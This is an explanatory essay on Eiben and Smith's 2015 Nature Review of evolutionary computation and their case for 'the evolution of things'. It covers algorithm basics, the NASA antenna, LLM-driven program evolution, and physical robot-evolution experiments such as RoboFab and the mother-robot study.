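# Eiben and Smith's "From evolutionary computation to the evolution of things"

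## The Review and the evolutionary algorithms it describes

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that uses Darwinian evolution to search for solutions to problems. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and varies them to make new ones. The idea is about as old as the computer; Alan Turing wrote about it in 1948. Separate groups of researchers later developed it under names such as genetic algorithms and evolution strategies, and in the 1990s these approaches merged into one field.

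In *From evolutionary computation to the evolution of things*, Eiben and Smith (2015) surveyed evolutionary computation for the readers of *Nature* and argued that it was about to move from software into physical machines. Gusz Eiben worked at VU University Amsterdam and Jim Smith at the University of the West of England in Bristol. They had already written the textbook *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing* (2003) together. Their seven-page Review came out on 28 May, in an issue with a special section on machine intelligence, which Nature (2015) announced on its cover. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the Review alongside "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and reviews of reinforcement learning and probabilistic machine learning.

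Physical evolution takes up little of the article's seven pages. It appears in the introduction, briefly in a passage on robot controllers, and in the closing Outlook. The rest explains how evolutionary algorithms work, compares them with natural evolution, and covers their applications, strengths and open research problems.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The designer of an evolutionary algorithm starts with a representation, a data structure that can encode any candidate solution. The encoded form is the genotype, and the solution it specifies is the phenotype. Eiben and Smith give four common kinds of genotype. Strings of bits suit a series of yes-or-no decisions, and permutations suit problems of ordering, such as planning a route. Vectors of real numbers can hold dimensions or masses, and trees can hold equations and program code.

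The fitness function then gives each phenotype a score. Selection uses this score twice, first to choose parents and then to decide which parents and offspring go through to the next generation. Selection is usually random but weighted by fitness, so fitter individuals are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. This randomness makes the search less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution that is better than everything near it.

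The algorithm creates new candidates by working on genotypes. Mutation randomly changes some of one parent's values, while recombination mixes values from two or more parents. Both operations must produce a valid genotype. For example, a mutated route must still visit every stop once, so a suitable mutation swaps two stops. The offspring then replace some of the older individuals, and the cycle repeats until the program reaches a stopping point the designer has set.

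In an evolutionary algorithm, only the translation from genotype to phenotype and the fitness function depend on the problem. Someone who can express a problem in one of the standard genotypes can use existing components for the rest, which largely explains why the method has spread to so many fields.

The Review's worked example is fitting a model to data. The task is to find a formula that predicts one column of a table of measurements from the others. Nobody knows beforehand how complicated the formula should be, so the genotype is a tree that can grow or shrink. For example, the tree for 3x + 2 has a plus sign at its root, the product 3 × x on one branch and the number 2 on the other. A formula's error is the sum of its prediction errors over all the data points, and its fitness is 1 divided by that error. The population holds 100 formulas, and one generation runs as follows.

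1. The algorithm draws 50 parents. A formula's chance in the draw is proportional to its fitness, so a formula with an error of 2 has twice the chance of one with an error of 4.
2. It sorts the 50 parents at random into 25 pairs.
3. Each pair swaps randomly chosen branches and so yields two offspring, 50 in all. If 3x + 2 and x − 5 exchange the 2 for the x, the offspring are 3x + x and 2 − 5.
4. Mutation replaces one random branch in each of the 50 offspring with a newly generated one.
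5. The 50 mutated children join their 50 parents to form the next generation, and the 50 formulas that lost the draw disappear.

The offspring 2 − 5 is a constant and nearly worthless as a model. This kind of variation doesn't take quality into account, so the algorithm depends on selection to remove poor formulas. Selection involves chance, so it can also remove the best formula of a generation. The parents keep their existing scores, so each generation needs 50 new evaluations, and a run of 200 generations needs about 10,000. This takes very little computation when an evaluation means putting numbers into a formula.

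### Natural and artificial evolution

Eiben and Smith grant that one could call all this a poor model of biology. They hold that it is a form of evolution nonetheless, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that evolution must follow wherever there is variation, heredity and selection. Their comparison of the two runs over six points:

| | Natural evolution | Evolutionary algorithms |
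|---|---|---|
| Fitness | An effect that an observer measures after reproduction | A score, set in advance, that drives reproduction |
| Selection | Many forces at once: environment, rivals, predators | A random draw weighted by the score |
| Genotype to phenotype | Complex biochemical development, which the environment influences | Usually a simple calculation |
| Variation | One or two parents, plus some gene transfer between individuals | Any number of parents |
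| Births and deaths | Independent of one another, with no central control | Usually synchronised by a central program |
| Population | Spread over space; varies in size and can die out | Usually constant in size; anyone can mate with anyone |

The most important difference between natural evolution and an evolutionary algorithm is when fitness is determined. A biologist who calls one finch fitter than another is reporting, after the fact, how many descendants each left. In an evolutionary algorithm, fitness is computed first and then used to select which individuals reproduce. The designer therefore decides what the population evolves towards, and a quality that the fitness function leaves out has no direct influence on selection. Animal and plant breeding falls between the two. Breeders have chosen which individuals mate for thousands of years, but they could not redesign the genotype or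 the way it mutates. With a computer, designers can do both.

The rows on births, deaths and population describe a second kind of control. In the model-fitting example, the algorithm removes 50 formulas whenever it adds 50, so the population stays at 100, the size the programmer set. In nature no such rule links births to deaths, and together they determine the population's size.

### The record in 2015

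The Review's most prominent example is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, a set of three satellites of about 25 kilograms each, built to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. The mission's managers had hired a contractor, who designed an antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a competing one.

Each antenna's genotype was a tree of building instructions. An instruction either added a piece of wire of a given length or turned by a given angle about one of three axes. Following the instructions in order produced one bent wire arm, and four copies of the arm made an antenna. A simulator then estimated its performance. The fitness function multiplied three penalties, so lower scores were better. The first measured how much of the signal the antenna would reflect back instead of transmitting.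 The second measured how far its gain, the strength of its signal in a given direction, deviated from the target. The third counted the directions in which gain fell below the permitted minimum.

The first antenna evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission met the requirements and was in testing when the mission's orbit changed. The satellites now also needed coverage straight overhead, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna has a blind spot. The team evolved a new design in less than a month, and it launched with the mission on 22 March 2006. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together reached 80%, and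 two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with about five for the conventional one.

Eiben and Smith fairly present the quick redesign as a strength of the method, but the engineers did much of the adjusting themselves. They replaced four arms with one, ruled out branching wires because they had found them hard to make precisely, and rewrote the fitness function. The algorithm then searched the space they had defined. The search ran entirely in simulation, and the engineers built metal antennas only at the end. Linden and colleagues expected similar success only where simulators are fast and accurate enough.

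Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's work, published in *Science* in 2009, is closer to the model-fitting example. As Eiben and Smith describe it, Schmidt and Lipson used an evolutionary algorithm to find equations that fit motion-tracking data from physical systems, ranging from simple oscillators to chaotic double pendulums. With very little built-in knowledge of physics, the algorithm found several conservation laws. Physicists already knew these laws, which made them a good test of the algorithm.

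### Evolutionary search with language models

A decade later, some of the most prominent evolutionary systems keep the loop that the Review describes but change the source of the mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. A large language model reads some of the better programs in the population and writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then runs and scores them.

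Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes. Calling a language model takes far more computation than checking one candidate packing. They therefore evolved programs that search for packings, ran each for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. A single mutation by the language model could thus lead to millions of quick checks. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It fell short in others, and struggled where the score did not rise gradually as candidates got closer to a solution. The method is also used in industry. Google DeepMind, in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that one circuit design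 from the system had been built into its next generation of AI chips.

Eiben and Smith counted freedom from human preconceptions among the advantages of evolutionary algorithms, but a language model's mutations draw on much of what people have written about a problem. This makes it hard to tell how much evolution contributes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs, each 100 steps long, of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The best program was a median of six generations from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most of the steps went into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some gains came from new algorithmic structure, but the most common edit was retuning numerical settings.

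The same runs show that programs can overfit to a fitness score fixed in advance. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs for the contest problems on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one case, a program's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

### Limits

Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers". A run ends with a good solution, but often nobody can tell whether a better one exists. For many problems, exact methods take too long to be practical because their running time grows so fast with problem size, so an approximate answer is worth having. Finding one this way requires that similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. Otherwise, the children of good parents would be no better than random guesses.

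Theory offers only modest help. Mathematicians have proved results on whether certain algorithms converge in the long run and, more recently, on how long they should take, but the dynamics of an evolving population are too complex for a general account. The best-known result, David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, implies that no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some problems must do worse on others. Eiben and Smith call an evolutionary algorithm "the second best solver for any problem". A purpose-built method will often beat it, but may take years to build.

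If no method is best for every problem, an advantage has to come from fitting the method to the problem, which people usually do. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured how much this matters by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with a much simpler procedure. The simple procedure shows a language model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran and asks for more, with no selection by fitness. On a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. For one of the nine, where lower is better, search had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every method they tested reached 0.3482. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and AlphaEvolve's published results, probably from larger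 budgets, remained well ahead on at least one of them. Still, the result fits the story of the antenna, whose success owed much to the engineers' choice of what to search.

The other constraint is the number of evaluations. "Evolution is a slow learner", Eiben and Smith write, and the evidence they cite on how slow is mixed. One systematic comparison found that conventional mathematical methods do better when few evaluations are possible, and that evolutionary algorithms overtake them as the number grows. In a book that draws on years of industrial applications, Thomas Bäck and colleagues find instead that evolution strategies work best when evaluations are very scarce. Eiben and Smith note that this contradicts the field's common wisdom but do not resolve it. They mostly count on faster and more parallel computers, and on surrogate models, which are quickly computed approximations of the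 fitness function that researchers correct with an occasional full test.

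## What "the evolution of things" means and the case for it

Faster computers and surrogate models speed up evolution as long as most of the testing happens in software. By 2015 Eiben had spent several years arguing that evolution should move from software to the physical world. *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) proposed evolving physical objects, so that the individuals that reproduce and die are robots, bacteria or other tangible things, an approach it also called embodied artificial evolution. It was a position paper without experiments, meant to give a common name to separate work in robotics, chemistry and synthetic biology.

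### The definition

The 2011 definition has four parts:

1. The population consists of physical units, not just virtual individuals in a computer.
2. Birth and death are real. Reproduction makes new objects, and selection for survival eliminates existing ones.
3. No central loop runs the process. The individuals carry out reproduction and selection themselves, each in its own time, so the population can grow or shrink.
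4. Fitness can combine performance on a set task with "open-ended, environmental fitness", which is roughly success at surviving and reproducing in the surroundings.

A year later, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) published a revised definition in a journal article, *Embodied artificial evolution*. They kept the rule against a central loop but added that, strictly speaking, a system can be embodied without following it. Under the 2011 clause on fitness, a mixture of task and environment "can" drive evolution, whereas in the 2012 version the environment always plays a part and the set task is optional. They also dropped the word "open-ended" from the definition, although elsewhere in the paper they still wrote of combining open-ended with directed evolution.

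Eiben's *In Vivo Veritas* (2014) narrowed the subject to "animate" things, which can sense, decide and act. He was willing to call these robots, whatever they were made of. He repeated that no central agency would direct their evolution, but he also wanted a central "Birth Clinic" to build every new robot, so that people could stop the process by closing the clinic. These ideas are compatible if the robots choose when and with whom to mate and the clinic only builds the offspring. Still, robots that depend on one factory are less autonomous than the population Eiben and colleagues described in 2011.

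The 2014 paper also suggests how the two kinds of fitness could be combined. The environment alone determines which robots survive, and performance on the user's task influences which survivors become parents. With this arrangement, small robots in simulated swarms did useful work without becoming worse at surviving.

Without a central loop, the population can die out, a problem that most evolutionary algorithms avoid by keeping population size constant. Eiben describes a simulation in which agents decided whether to mate and could learn from experience. Producing offspring used up the parents' energy and brought them no benefit, so the agents learned not to mate and the population died out. The researchers prevented this by rewarding agents for mating, but could not establish how large the reward should be.

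Open-ended evolution has no fixed task and can keep producing new forms. Environmental fitness removes the fixed task but does not guarantee new forms. Robots selected only for keeping their batteries charged might settle on one good design and stay there. Miikkulainen and Forrest (2021), in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation*, explain that natural evolution keeps going because innovations become building blocks for later ones. Once cells had evolved the citric acid cycle, which they use to produce energy, many other chemical pathways could evolve around it. Eiben and Smith do not use the term "open-ended" in the Review. Their description of machines that keep evolving in use implies evolution without a fixed end point, but they do not claim that such machines would produce new forms indefinitely.

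### Borderline cases

Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack had already used the phrase "embodied evolution" for groups of robots that evolve their controllers, the software that governs their behaviour, while their bodies stay the same. The evolutionary algorithm runs on the robots, which exchange genotypes when they meet. Controllers that make their robots perform well are more likely to reproduce. Eiben and colleagues call this weakly embodied evolution, because the controllers are born and die as software. In strongly embodied evolution, the bodies are born and die. By 2014 Eiben was using "the evolution of things" for the strong form only.

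Weakly embodied evolution still differs from evolution in a simulator. The number of robots is fixed, and a bad controller can wreck the robot that runs it. The experimenters also cannot repeat a test under exactly the same conditions, so the scores are noisy.

The GOLEM project, which Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack published in 2000, evolved robot bodies and controllers together in simulation. The researchers built the resulting robots afterwards, so no robot had a physical parent. In 2012, Eiben and colleagues classified such cases by separating the evolutionary process from its result. In most evolutionary computing, both are digital. In GOLEM, as with the antenna for Space Technology 5, the process was digital and the result was physical. The evolution of things requires both to be physical.

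Molecubes, robots made of identical modules, are almost the reverse case. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues showed that such a robot could assemble a copy of itself from spare modules, so parent and offspring were both physical. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) nevertheless denied that the system was evolutionary, because it had no genotype and every copy was identical, which left no variation for selection to act on. The 2011 definition takes variation and heredity for granted, so it does not list them as conditions. In 2011 Eiben and colleagues even listed self-replicating modules from the group behind Molecubes among the work that came closer to their idea than evolving controllers did.

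Designed bacteria count as strongly embodied, and nobody has to engineer a way for them to reproduce. But it is hard to get them to evolve towards what the designer wants. A programmer can replace one mutation operator with another in a few lines of code, but changing how molecules interact inside a cell may be nearly impossible. A bacterium also has no controller that an experimenter could evolve separately from its body.

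Artificial evolution already has a strong record in living matter. Miikkulainen and Forrest cite Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for evolving enzymes through random mutation and selection for a chosen function. The 2011 and 2012 papers even treat livestock breeding as a special case of embodied artificial evolution. By that definition, the evolution of things is thousands of years old, so the Review's claim to novelty is limited to evolving machines.

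### The "second major transition"

Eiben and Smith present the evolution of things as the second of two major transitions. In the twentieth century, computer scientists carried the principles of evolution from living things, or "wetware", into software. In the twenty-first, engineers would carry them from software into hardware. Eiben and Smith write that in the long term this "could lead to a disruptive robotic technology" in which selection and reproduction replace design and production, with no human designers or human-operated factories. The accepted manuscript had "can lead" instead of "could lead". The caption to the diagram of the two transitions changed similarly, from new technologies that "enable" the evolution of physical objects to ones that "will enable" it. Eiben and Smith thus hedge their forecast of production without people, but they are more confident that the transition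 has begun, writing that evolutionary computing "is now starting" to make it.

Biologists use "major transition" differently, for a change in which separate individuals combine into a new kind of individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the term well known in a book on how this has happened repeatedly. For example, replicating molecules joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into multicellular bodies. The members of each group took on different roles and lost the ability to reproduce alone, so selection began to act on the group as a whole.

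The transitions Eiben and Smith describe are changes of medium that people bring about. A robot that evolves in a workshop can be as much a separate individual as one that evolves in a simulator. Robots that built and bred other robots would complete the move to hardware without making a transition in the biologists' sense.

Miikkulainen and Forrest find that evolutionary computation has not yet produced a major transition of the biological kind. People can build in higher levels of organisation by hand. For example, researchers evolved networks that let virtual creatures run, turn and hit, packaged these as modules, and used them to evolve pursuit and attack. The creatures' behaviour became more complex, but people had designed each new level. Biologists can describe what happened in the natural transitions, but they do not yet understand the mechanism well enough for programmers to copy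 it, and moving evolution from software to physical objects does not supply that knowledge.

### Evolution in any medium

Eiben and Smith's case rests on four claims, though they do not set it out as a formal argument. The most general claim, which they take from Dennett, is that variation, heredity and selection must produce evolution. If so, it should not matter whether the individuals are made of cells, code or plastic.

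However, in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015), the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor argues that open-ended evolution needs more than these basic Darwinian ingredients. His five requirements include a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions, and individuals that can have offspring more complex than themselves. A robot factory with a dozen types of part might well not allow that much diversity.

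Population size is another concern, because populations of physical robots would probably be even smaller than those in most evolutionary algorithms. In nature, weak selection in large populations lets neutral and slightly harmful mutations persist, and some later contribute to major improvements. Miikkulainen and Forrest note that most evolutionary algorithms use small populations and strong selection, which remove such mutations almost immediately.

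Eiben replied to such doubts in *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021). He argued that engineers need to implement the principles of evolution but not nature's particular mechanisms, and cited four decades of evolutionary computing as evidence. This is a good answer if the aim is to solve a given design problem, but a weaker one if the aim is open-ended evolution, which software has not convincingly achieved either.

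He took the question of speed more seriously. Natural evolution needed billions of years to produce sophisticated organisms. Robots can evolve in a useful time only if the process has high sample efficiency, reaching a good design after building and testing few candidates. In the model-fitting example, a run of 200 generations needed about 10,000 evaluations. If building and testing each robot took one hour, a single production line would need almost 14 months for that many.

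Eiben's main remedy is learning. Recombination can give a newborn robot a motor that its inherited controller cannot drive, so a good body may fail for lack of a suitable controller. The "Triangle of Life", a life cycle that Eiben and others proposed in 2013, therefore gives each new robot an infancy in which it learns to use its body. The robot may reproduce only after passing a test. Eiben also proposed filtering genotypes and combining physical evolution with simulation. These measures make better use of each physical robot, though learning itself takes time.

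### Building the robots

Eiben and Smith next claim that 3D printing and smaller, more powerful robots have made evolution in hardware feasible. They cite one piece of work on the automated creation of physical objects, in which Richard Preen and Larry Bull evolved wind turbines. A turbine needs a good shape but does not have to sense its surroundings or decide what to do.

Four months before the Review appeared, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at Smith's university, wrote in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015) that one could count the real robots with evolved bodies on the fingers of one hand. As far as he knew, their makers had all followed GOLEM in evolving the robots in simulation and building only the winner. At least one team, John Long's, had instead built and tested successive generations of swimming robots in hardware, but building a generation by hand took days to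 weeks.

The main obstacle was making the parts. In 2011, Eiben and colleagues had already written that robots could be assembled from ready-made modules, but that reproducing the modules themselves was unsolved "even in principle" because motors, gears and microelectronics are so complex. Ten years later, *Real-World Robot Evolution* still listed good motors and logic boards among the things nobody could print. Eiben added that nobody had yet built the full system he had outlined in 2012.

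He answers that robots do not have to make their own parts. A factory can print the body, take motors, cameras and processors from a store that he calls an "organ bank", and have a machine or a person assemble them. Selection, reproduction and heredity remain, since the genotype still determines which parts go where. Winfield had described much the same arrangement as an "evofactory" and contrasted it with "smart matter" that mates and replicates without any infrastructure. Symbrion, a European project on modular robots, had aimed for smart matter with only limited success. The claim about fabrication is therefore credible for robots made in an evofactory, the kind engineers later attempted. But an evofactory needs a supply of manufactured components, so "without human-operated facilities" would also have to apply to the production of motors and chips.

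### Adapting after deployment

Engineers normally design a machine and then deploy it. Eiben and Smith propose a "design–deploy–adapt loop", in which the machine keeps evolving while it is in use. They argue that the internet and the physical world are too complex and changeable to model perfectly, so a design tested beforehand will meet conditions its makers did not foresee.

That is true of many environments, but it does not show that bodies should evolve. The Review's examples are web crawlers, search strategies, software for smart devices and robot controllers. These are all software, so the argument as it stands supports only weakly embodied evolution. Even there, learning is an alternative to evolution, because a single robot can learn from its own experience without having offspring or trying out random variants that may damage it.

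The case for evolving robot bodies depends on there being tasks for which nobody knows the right body. In 2021 Eiben gave the example of a robot that monitors a remote rainforest. It might need legs, wheels or both, and it might do better if it were small enough to slip through the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it. Learning can't settle these questions, because it only improves how a robot uses the body it already has.

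For the rainforest, however, Eiben proposes breeding robots under supervision in a mock-up such as a garden, stopping when one performs well, and manufacturing copies of it. This keeps the usual sequence of design followed by deployment, but uses evolution for the design. The garden is also only a model of the forest, so robots could adapt to peculiarities of the garden. His example of evolution that continues after deployment is a mission to make another planet habitable, where a factory builds new robots from local materials or stored parts. Adaptation without engineers would be valuable on such a mission, but the technology is much further away. The nearer application therefore lacks the loop that the Review presents as the main novelty.

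### The richness of matter

Finally, Eiben and Smith argue that evolution in hardware can exploit physical properties that software lacks. They refer to these as "the richness of matter", a phrase they borrow from Chrisantha Fernando, George Kampis and Eörs Szathmáry. A simulated robot has only the properties that a programmer gave it, while a real one also bends, slips and wears out in ways nobody specified.

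Eiben illustrates the limits of simulation with his own work. He and his colleagues compared two simulated populations in the same environment. Agents in one population inherited both their bodies and their minds, while those in the other inherited only their bodies and developed their minds by learning. The two populations evolved entirely different bodies. This was interesting, but the simulated world was so simple that Eiben could not say whether it revealed anything general. He argues that using real robots would eliminate the reality gap, the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and how it performs when built.

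This holds only if the robots evolve in the place where they will work. Doncieux, Eiben and colleagues (2015) also note in *Evolutionary robotics* that tests on real robots take time and wear out the machines, so researchers usually rely on simulation for at least part of the process. Using simulation reduces the number of real tests but brings back some of the reality gap.

Eiben and Smith also expect physical evolution to help biologists, who have only life on Earth to study. They quote Maynard Smith's 1992 *Nature* article "Byte-sized evolution", in which he wrote that "we cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second" evolving system and would have to look at artificial ones. His remark applies to software at least as well as to robots, and Doncieux and colleagues name two computer programs, Avida and Aevol, as examples of what he asked for. Biologists can also watch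 living organisms evolve. One experiment had by then followed bacteria in the laboratory for 25 years, though nothing comparable is practical for animals that reproduce slowly.

Robots are most useful to biologists for questions in which bodies and physical forces matter, such as how a way of moving or communicating evolved. Even then, a robot is a simplified model of an animal, and researchers have to show that it resembles the animal in the respects they are studying. Long's team, for example, used swimming robots to test a hypothesis about how early vertebrates evolved their backbones. The water exerted real forces that the team didn't have to program. But building each generation by hand severely limited how many experiments the team could run and how many generations each could last.

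## How the Review was received and what has been built since

Researchers have cited the Review both as a general reference on evolutionary algorithms and for its forecast that evolution would move into hardware. The first use appears to be common. Of five papers that cited the Review in 2023 and 2024, two present optimisation methods modelled on slime mould and on pigeons, one is about designing large steel frames, and one is about digital organisms. Only the fifth, a survey of automated robot design, is close in subject to the Review's Outlook. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the Review's content, which is mostly about software.

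The clearest support for the forecast comes from Eiben and his collaborators. Eiben co-wrote *Evolving embodied intelligence from materials to machines* (2019), which credits the Review with a "new era", and *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024), which describes the move to physical evolution as one of the field's ultimate goals. For the term "evolution of things", the 2024 paper cites *Towards Autonomous Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Hart and colleagues, 2021), a chapter from the same project, rather than the Review.

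Other researchers have evolved robot bodies without drawing on Eiben's work. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites GOLEM and several later projects but nothing by him. The Review seems to have given one network of researchers a name for their programme, but not to have set the agenda for the field.

### Evolution without simulation

Three weeks after the Review appeared, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) published *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, which reported an experiment with 500 robots that evolved entirely in hardware. A robotic arm, the "mother robot", picked up cubes and stuck them together with hot glue. Some cubes had a motor that turned one face, and the others were plain wood.

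The genotype was a list of one to five genes, one for each cube, as Ackerman explains in *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial Evolution*. Each gene specified how to orient the cube, where to glue it and how to run its motor, so the body and the controller evolved together. The arm placed each finished robot in a test area, where an overhead camera recorded how well it moved. The best designs passed to the next generation unchanged, and mutation and recombination produced the rest. A mutation could add a cube, remove one or change a single setting.

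The researchers ran the experiment five times, with ten generations of ten robots each, and fitness rose by more than 40% every time. They gave each robot only one trial, although many gaits were unstable and a winning design often did worse when the arm built it again. They found that selection still tended to favour designs that performed consistently.

People still took the robots apart by hand and, in some runs, helped build them. The robots had no sensors, and an external computer drove their motors. Births and deaths were physical, as Eiben's definition of the evolution of things requires, but a central program chose the parents and only one robot existed at a time. Even so, Brodbeck and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that a population of robot bodies can improve over several generations without a simulator. They suggested adding a simulator to screen out poor candidates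 before the arm built them.

Eiben's group in Amsterdam wanted robots that shared a space and could "meet and mate". *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes the Robot Baby project, in which two parent robots produced a child that combined traits from both. People assembled the child by hand and put it in the parents' arena. The project, which the team called a proof of concept, demonstrated inheritance and recombination in physical robots. It showed reproduction more than evolution, because there can be no selection among offspring when there is only one.

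### Making each robot count

In 2021 Eiben reviewed this record in *Real-World Robot Evolution: Why Would it (not) Work?* He judged that the robots built so far were too simple to be of practical use. Most had no sensors, and their only task was to move. His main worry was sample efficiency. For a rough calculation, he assumed that building a robot takes 12 hours, installing a new controller takes 10 seconds and a test takes one minute. At those rates, building and testing 1,000 robots one after another would take about 501 days, while testing 1,000 controllers in one robot would take less than a day.

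Because of this difference, Eiben considers the infancy stage of the Triangle of Life optional in simulation but essential in hardware. The test at the end of infancy keeps untested genes out of the population. Nick Cheney and colleagues had proposed almost the reverse for simulated robots. Their algorithm lets young robots reproduce but is not allowed to remove them, so a new kind of body has time to acquire a suitable controller. Eiben reported that a comparison of the two approaches was under way.

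Eiben's genotype filters reject bad designs before anyone builds them. One filter checks whether the available machines can make the robot. For example, a part may have an overhang that the printer cannot manage, or the assembly arm may be unable to reach a joint. Another checks whether the robot could function, since a body without a battery or a motor is not worth building. The filters save time, but they also make what can evolve depend partly on the factory's limitations.

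Finally, Eiben wanted to run a simulated population and a physical one side by side as a single species. Both would use the same kind of genotype, so a robot could have one simulated and one physical parent. Simulation would supply promising designs with few resources, and physical tests would favour genes that worked in reality.

These measures address the right problem, but they do so by reducing the number of physical robots. In a hybrid system especially, the more useful the simulator is, the less of the evolution takes place in hardware.

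### Twenty robots in four generations

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration of four British and Dutch universities, put much of this into practice. Eiben and Winfield both took part. The project's evofactory, RoboFab, has two 3D printers that make custom body parts and a robotic arm that assembles them. Buchanan and colleagues report an experiment in which the robots had to explore a walled arena about two metres across. Each robot's fitness was the share of the arena's 64 floor tiles it visited.

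1. Ten separate populations evolved in simulation, with a budget of 50 robots each.
2. From these 500 designs, the team selected five that scored well and had unusual bodies, and built them.
3. Each physical robot ran ten trials with the controller it had evolved in simulation. It then tried 80 variations of that controller, and the best one ran ten more trials. The average of those last ten was the robot's fitness.
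4. A ranking combined fitness with a measure of how varied the robot's mutated offspring would be. Mutated copies of the top four robots then started the next ten simulated populations.

Four cycles produced about 2,000 simulated designs and 20 physical robots. Before any learning on the physical robots, the second generation did better on average than the first, but the third did worse than the second. The researchers saw an upward trend overall when they compared robots of the same rank across generations, such as the best of each. With five robots per generation and a single run, the trend could be due to chance, and Buchanan and colleagues call for more generations and other tasks.

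RoboFab assembled 11 of the 20 robots without a fault. The arm had no camera and fetched each component from a fixed position, so it failed when a person had put a component slightly out of place. Misplaced components affected four robots, and loose cables affected three. One error could cause a series of others, so somebody had to watch the machine. Brodbeck's team had reported a success rate of 95%, but with much simpler robots.

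The project came closer than any before it to the system Eiben had outlined, with sensors, learning, automated assembly and feedback from hardware to simulation. But the physical robots did not reproduce directly, because their descendants went through a round of simulated evolution before the team built any of them.

### A different reality gap for each robot

Engineers who work with one robot can measure how it differs from its simulation and correct the simulator. Evolution keeps changing the body, so the correction may not suit the next robot. In 2015, Samuelsen and Glette noticed that evolved robots that dragged themselves lost more performance in reality than those that walked. Buchanan and colleagues later examined this more closely with six robots with different combinations of wheels and legs.

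In simulation the six robots performed almost equally well, each visiting between 14 and 18 tiles. In the real arena, wheeled robots got stuck on the small ridges between tiles, in much the same way each time. Legged robots usually did better, though their results varied more from trial to trial. The researchers then tested 100 variations of each robot's controller. All six improved, and the wheeled ones appeared to improve the most.

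The timing of selection therefore matters a great deal. Legs are likely to win if robots are ranked on arrival from the simulator, and wheels if the robots learn first. Six robots in one arena cannot show how large the effect is in general, but the result supports Eiben's view that each new robot needs to learn. It also makes the simulator a less reliable filter than would be ideal for his hybrid scheme.

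One response is to favour designs whose simulated performance matches reality. However, *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out that the best designs often exploit peculiarities of their surroundings, which are the hardest to simulate. Avoiding designs that transfer badly can therefore remove most of the best ones.

### The cost of 5,000 robots

The model-fitting example in the Review produces 50 offspring per generation. A robot experiment on that scale that lasted 100 generations would need 5,000 builds. In the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, printing a body took 4 hours and 3 minutes on average. The print bed then cooled for about 25 minutes, and attaching the components took only 3 to 6 minutes. Some estimates of the time for 5,000 robots, assuming that nothing goes wrong, are:

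| Production | Time for 5,000 robots |
|---|---|
| One printer running day and night, printing time only | 2.3 years |
| One RoboFab with one printer in working hours, 10 robots a week | 9.6 years |
| Two RoboFabs with three printers each, 60 robots a week | 1.6 years |
| One production line at Eiben's assumed 12 hours per robot | 6.8 years |

Using ready-made modules would make building the robots faster. Buchanan and colleagues cite a system by Moreno and Faiña in which a camera-guided robotic arm builds a robot in under five minutes by joining modules with magnets. At five minutes each, 5,000 robots would take about 17 days. However, the range of possible bodies would be narrower, because evolution can only rearrange the modules that engineers have designed.

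Learning would then become the bottleneck. Each robot in the project's experiment went through 100 trials. Eiben assumed 70 seconds per trial, including the time to install a controller, so learning would take almost two hours per robot, or about 13 months for 5,000 robots in one arena. More arenas would shorten the wait but add cost and require more supervision. A laboratory could build and train a few hundred robots, but not the numbers usual in evolutionary computing, at least if the robots have custom bodies.

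### Evolving in simulation and building the winners

Researchers who evolve bodies in simulation avoid most of this cost, and by 2026 they could produce far more capable robots than GOLEM's. Guo and colleagues evolved robots that handle objects but need not look like hands. Each robot has a central body, up to five limbs and up to 25 joints. Its genotype is a list of 32 numbers, which a neural network translates into a body one part at a time. The researchers trained this network so that similar genotypes give similar bodies, which makes the search easier. An evolution strategy generates new genotypes, and each resulting robot learns to control its body in thousands of simulated environments at once.

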